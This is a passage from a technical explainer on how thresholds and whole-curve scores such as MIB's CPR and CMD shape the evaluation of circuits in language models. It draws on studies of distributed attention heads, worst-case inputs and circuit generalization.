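The threshold also determines which model looks simpler. At 70%, the ordinary model has a smaller circuit than the adversarially trained model, but at 95% its circuit is eight times the size of the other's. Elimadi regards anything below 85% as too unfaithful to count as a circuit, and at or above that level the adversarially trained model's circuit never has more edges. But 85% is also a choice of threshold, and it is stricter than the usual 80%.

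### Scoring the whole curve

To stop the threshold from deciding comparisons between search methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, proposed scoring each method over the whole curve. MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component knocked out. A circuit that recovers nothing has f = 0, and one that matches the network has f = 1. A circuit that prefers the right answer more strongly than the network does has f above 1.

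If Cₖ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and zero is best. Mueller and colleagues estimate both from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.

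Without its Negative Name Mover Heads, the indirect-object circuit scores 4.07, compared with 3.56 for the full model. If an empty circuit scores about zero, f is 1.14. CPR counts the extra 0.14 as a gain, while CMD counts it as an error. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that promote a behaviour, and CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including the components that work against the right answer.

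Both scores are meant to capture faithfulness and minimality together, but they penalize size only weakly. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing below some fraction of the model's edges and match the model perfectly above it. CMD then roughly equals that fraction, so needing 3% of the edges instead of 1% raises CMD by only 0.02. With the ten sizes that Mueller and colleagues use, circuits with at least a fifth of the edges determine about 85% of either score, while circuits with 1% or less, the ones a person might hope to read, determine about 1.4%.

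MIB also needs a measure of size that works for any kind of node. Keeping a node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, and keeping one coordinate of its output counts as keeping the corresponding fraction of them. Splitting a node and keeping every piece therefore leaves the size unchanged. This means the measure doesn't penalize redrawing the same graph, but it doesn't penalize needless divisions either. Circuits built from whole nodes score badly because each node adds many edges. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the better of the two node-based attribution methods had a CMD of 0.24, compared with 0.03 for its edge-based version.

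*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the benchmark. The table gives scores for the same task and model.

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (baseline) | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Average of four methods' edge scores | 2.43 | 0.03 |
| Selection that drops edges whose effects change sign between samples | 1.89 | 0.02 |

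More recently, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reported the top average CPR score on the public leaderboard, 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would score exactly 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues confirmed this across twelve combinations of model and task by adding up 1 − CMD, which would total 12 for perfect matches. The total was 1.0 for circuits from *Matryoshka attribution* and 9.1 for circuits from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method.

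They also propose a score that gives more weight to small circuits. It averages faithfulness over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale and gives no credit for exceeding the model. In one example, the first method recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward, while the second recovered nothing until it had about 1% of the components and then overshot. The second method scored higher on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and on 1 − CMD (0.95 to 0.94), but the first scored higher on the new measure (0.76 to 0.59). Scoring the whole curve removes the need to choose one threshold, but evaluators still have to decide how much weight to give each part of the curve.

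### A behaviour with no strong parts

No small group of heads produces the behaviour in the sentence-labelling task that Gao and Gao studied. Each prompt contains sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and ends with an unlabelled sentence. The researchers measure the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A margin of 2 nats makes the right label about seven times as probable as the wrong one.

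Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads. In the first stage, some of them copy each example's class to its label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety reader heads then attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copier heads turn the readers' output into logits. Another 24 heads, the brakes, suppress the most recent label so that the model doesn't favour it merely for being recent.

Removing any one head lowers the margin by at most 0.14 nats, and removing the most important reader lowers it by only 0.09. Yet removing twenty readers together lowers it by 0.74 nats, and removing the 24 brakes together raises it by 1.39. The heads have to work in groups because each directly contributes at most 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven. In practice, many more contribute. When the researchers changed the final sentence to one of the other class, 14 heads supplied half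 of the direct change in the answer, and it took 46 to supply 80%.

To test their circuit, Gao and Gao kept the heads they had identified and replaced the output of every other head with its value on another prompt of the same kind. They did this only at the last token and left the late MLP layers running, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them. The table gives the margin in nats for rare-word labels such as "zorp" and symbol labels such as "foo".

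| Heads kept | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 189 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| 79 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |

Gao and Gao summarize the 79-head result as about 60% of the margin. The table gives 59% for rare words and 49% for symbols. Replacing the other heads with their averages raises these to 77% and 60%.

The circuit of 189 heads adds 110 heads that matter when the labels are ordinary words, such as "animal" and "food". Its margin is more than double the full model's, because most of the late heads it leaves out reduce the margin. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete in the layers that do the reading. It contains enough heads to produce the answer, but its faithfulness on MIB's scale is about 2.3, which is further from the full model's score than an empty circuit's is.

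The researchers had chosen many of the heads by removing them one at a time and keeping those whose removal reduced the margin by more than 0.03 nats. In the first twenty layers, only one of 640 heads met this threshold, and 636 changed the margin by less than 0.02. They added the four strongest to the circuit. But removing all the remaining heads in those layers together still reduced the margin by 0.29 nats with rare-word labels and 0.16 with symbols, more than a quarter of the margin in both cases. Almost none of these heads matters much alone, so the component threshold left out a substantial part of what the model uses.

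The contrast is larger in Llama-3.2-3B. Removing 288 upper-layer heads one at a time never changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and for 271 of them the change was at most 0.03. Yet removing the 24 heads that ranked highest as brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats on new prompts, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.12. The group effect averages about 0.08 nats per head, which suggests that these heads partly compensate for one another when only one is removed.

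If so, some of them might pass the minimality test from the indirect-object study, which allows removing other heads first. Gao and Gao note that this test is more lenient than theirs and that they haven't run it. Their results show that no single head is necessary in the intact model, but not whether the circuit is minimal in Wang and colleagues' sense.

The measured fidelity also depended on the replacement values. An early version of the test took them from a prompt with the same sentences but a different pair of labels. In that version, the 79 heads seemed to exceed the full model by 0.49 nats with symbol labels. When the researchers matched the labels as well, the same heads fell short of the full model by 0.28 nats.

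### Splitting a head until every part fails

Dividing a network more finely can produce the same weakness artificially. Suppose that a head supplies 10% of the performance, and we redraw it as 64 parts that make equal contributions and simply add up. Each part supplies

10% / 64 ≈ 0.16%

With a component threshold of 1%, the head passes and all 64 parts fail. Removing other parts first doesn't help, since an additive part has the same effect whatever else is missing. (The pigeon network behaved differently because its output depended on whether a total reached a set level.)

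The bar penalizes fine detail, which minimality otherwise doesn't, but it responds only to how strong a part is and doesn't distinguish needless detail from necessary detail. Suppose that in one version of the head, all 64 parts carry the same signal, so the division is needless. In another version, each part handles a different name, so we need the division to say what the head does on a given sentence. If the names are equally common, every part has an average effect of 0.16% in both versions, and the bar rejects them all.

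A penalty on needless precision should replace 64 redundant parts with one head, which is the coarser description. The fidelity threshold instead deletes the parts and puts nothing in their place, so the circuit loses the full 10%.

We could lower the threshold in proportion to the size of the parts, to 1/64 of 1%. All 64 parts would then pass, and the division would again make no difference to the test's result. Shi and colleagues set an edge's threshold by comparing the edge with random edges, which might have a similar effect, since dividing the network more finely should weaken the random edges too.

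If the threshold applies to the whole circuit and is only 95%, a search can drop 32 of the 64 parts. In the version with identical signals, it can drop any 32, so there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ equally faithful circuits. Finer nodes allow more arbitrary choices at a given tolerance.

### What an average hides

Most thresholds apply to an average over many inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked instead for the inputs on which published circuits do worst. They tested three circuits on a million pairs each, pairing each of 1,000 task inputs with each of 1,000 other inputs that supplied the replacement values. The table gives the KL divergence between each circuit's predictions and the full model's.

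| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst cases for the indirect-object circuit often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that heads outside the circuit are dormant on most sentences but become active on these. The worst cases for the later-year circuit were predictable ones in which few years could follow the start year. In the ten worst, the circuit's top answer still matched the model's.

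This test is harsher than the original ones because the replacement values could come from a sentence with a different object and place as well as different names. That may partly explain the high averages, but it doesn't explain why romantic objects in particular cause trouble.

Comparing the circuit with the model example by example also avoids relying on the average. One test proposed by Shi and colleagues checks whether the two are equally likely to outperform each other. A circuit could still pass by doing much better than the model on half of the examples and much worse on the rest.

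The choice of examples also matters. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing things like the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant, always keeping the top 5% of edges, and tested it on related variants of the same task. Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Just one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in seven.

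The largest group of tests used prompts that list objects in boxes and ask what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A circuit that fails on later objects could therefore still have a high average faithfulness on a dataset of mostly first-object questions.

Rai and colleagues also searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mix of addition problems and the box task. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition, the same as a circuit found from addition alone, and 0.70 on the box task. Yet 55% of its edges appeared in the circuit for the box task but not in the one for addition. The faithfulness scores did not reveal that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

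The result also suggests that 5% of the edges is more than is necessary for addition. The two circuits are the same size, but only 43% of the mixed circuit's edges are also in the addition circuit, so the search replaced more than half of the addition circuit without reducing its faithfulness.

Some researchers also set a threshold for how often a component must appear across circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then kept the components that appeared in at least a given share of those circuits. With whole heads and MLP layers as nodes and a threshold of 50%, the shared components made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. With neurons as nodes, they made up only 3.9%, and raising the threshold to 85% left almost no neurons.

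The coarser nodes are consistent partly because they are general-purpose. Removing one task's circuit of heads and MLP layers hurt performance on that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did. The neuron circuits were much more task-specific. A strict consensus threshold would therefore favour coarse nodes even if they explain the task no better.

### Are the last few percent superfluous?

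Raising the fidelity threshold adds components to the circuit, and whether these are superfluous depends on how precisely we describe the behaviour. Suppose a head supplies 2% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 between "Mary" and "John", or about 0.07. If its effect is similar on every sentence, removing it changes which name the model prefers only when the two are almost tied. The head is therefore irrelevant to nearly every sentence if we ask why the model prefers "Mary", but it is part of the answer if we ask why the average difference is 3.56 rather than 3.49.

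A circuit can therefore include needless detail because the effect was described too precisely. If we only want to know which name gets the higher logit but require the circuit to reproduce 99% of the logit difference, the search will keep components whose only role is to match the exact number. A minimality test that uses the same measure won't remove these components, because they do affect the logit difference.

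This argument works for one weak component at a time but can fail for many together. In Gao and Gao's study, the early heads are individually negligible but jointly supply more than a quarter of the margin, so leaving them all out could change some answers. We can describe their joint contribution without listing hundreds of heads or assigning each one a role, by saying that the early layers together supply part of the margin.

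Averaging also hides the difference between a component that supplies 2% of the performance on every sentence and one that supplies all of it on 2% of sentences. We may be able to leave out the first, but we need the second to explain those sentences. The unidentified components that respond to romantic objects may be of the second kind. Measuring a component's effect on each sentence before dropping it would show which kind it is.

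Circuits with 85% faithfulness may be enough for a rough account of how Elimadi's two models choose a name, and at that level the two models' circuits are the same size. Predicting the logit difference closely means explaining eight times as many edges in the ordinary model as in the other. If a circuit is meant to support a safety guarantee, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that it has to describe the network's behaviour on all inputs, in which case components that matter only in rare cases are among the most important to keep.
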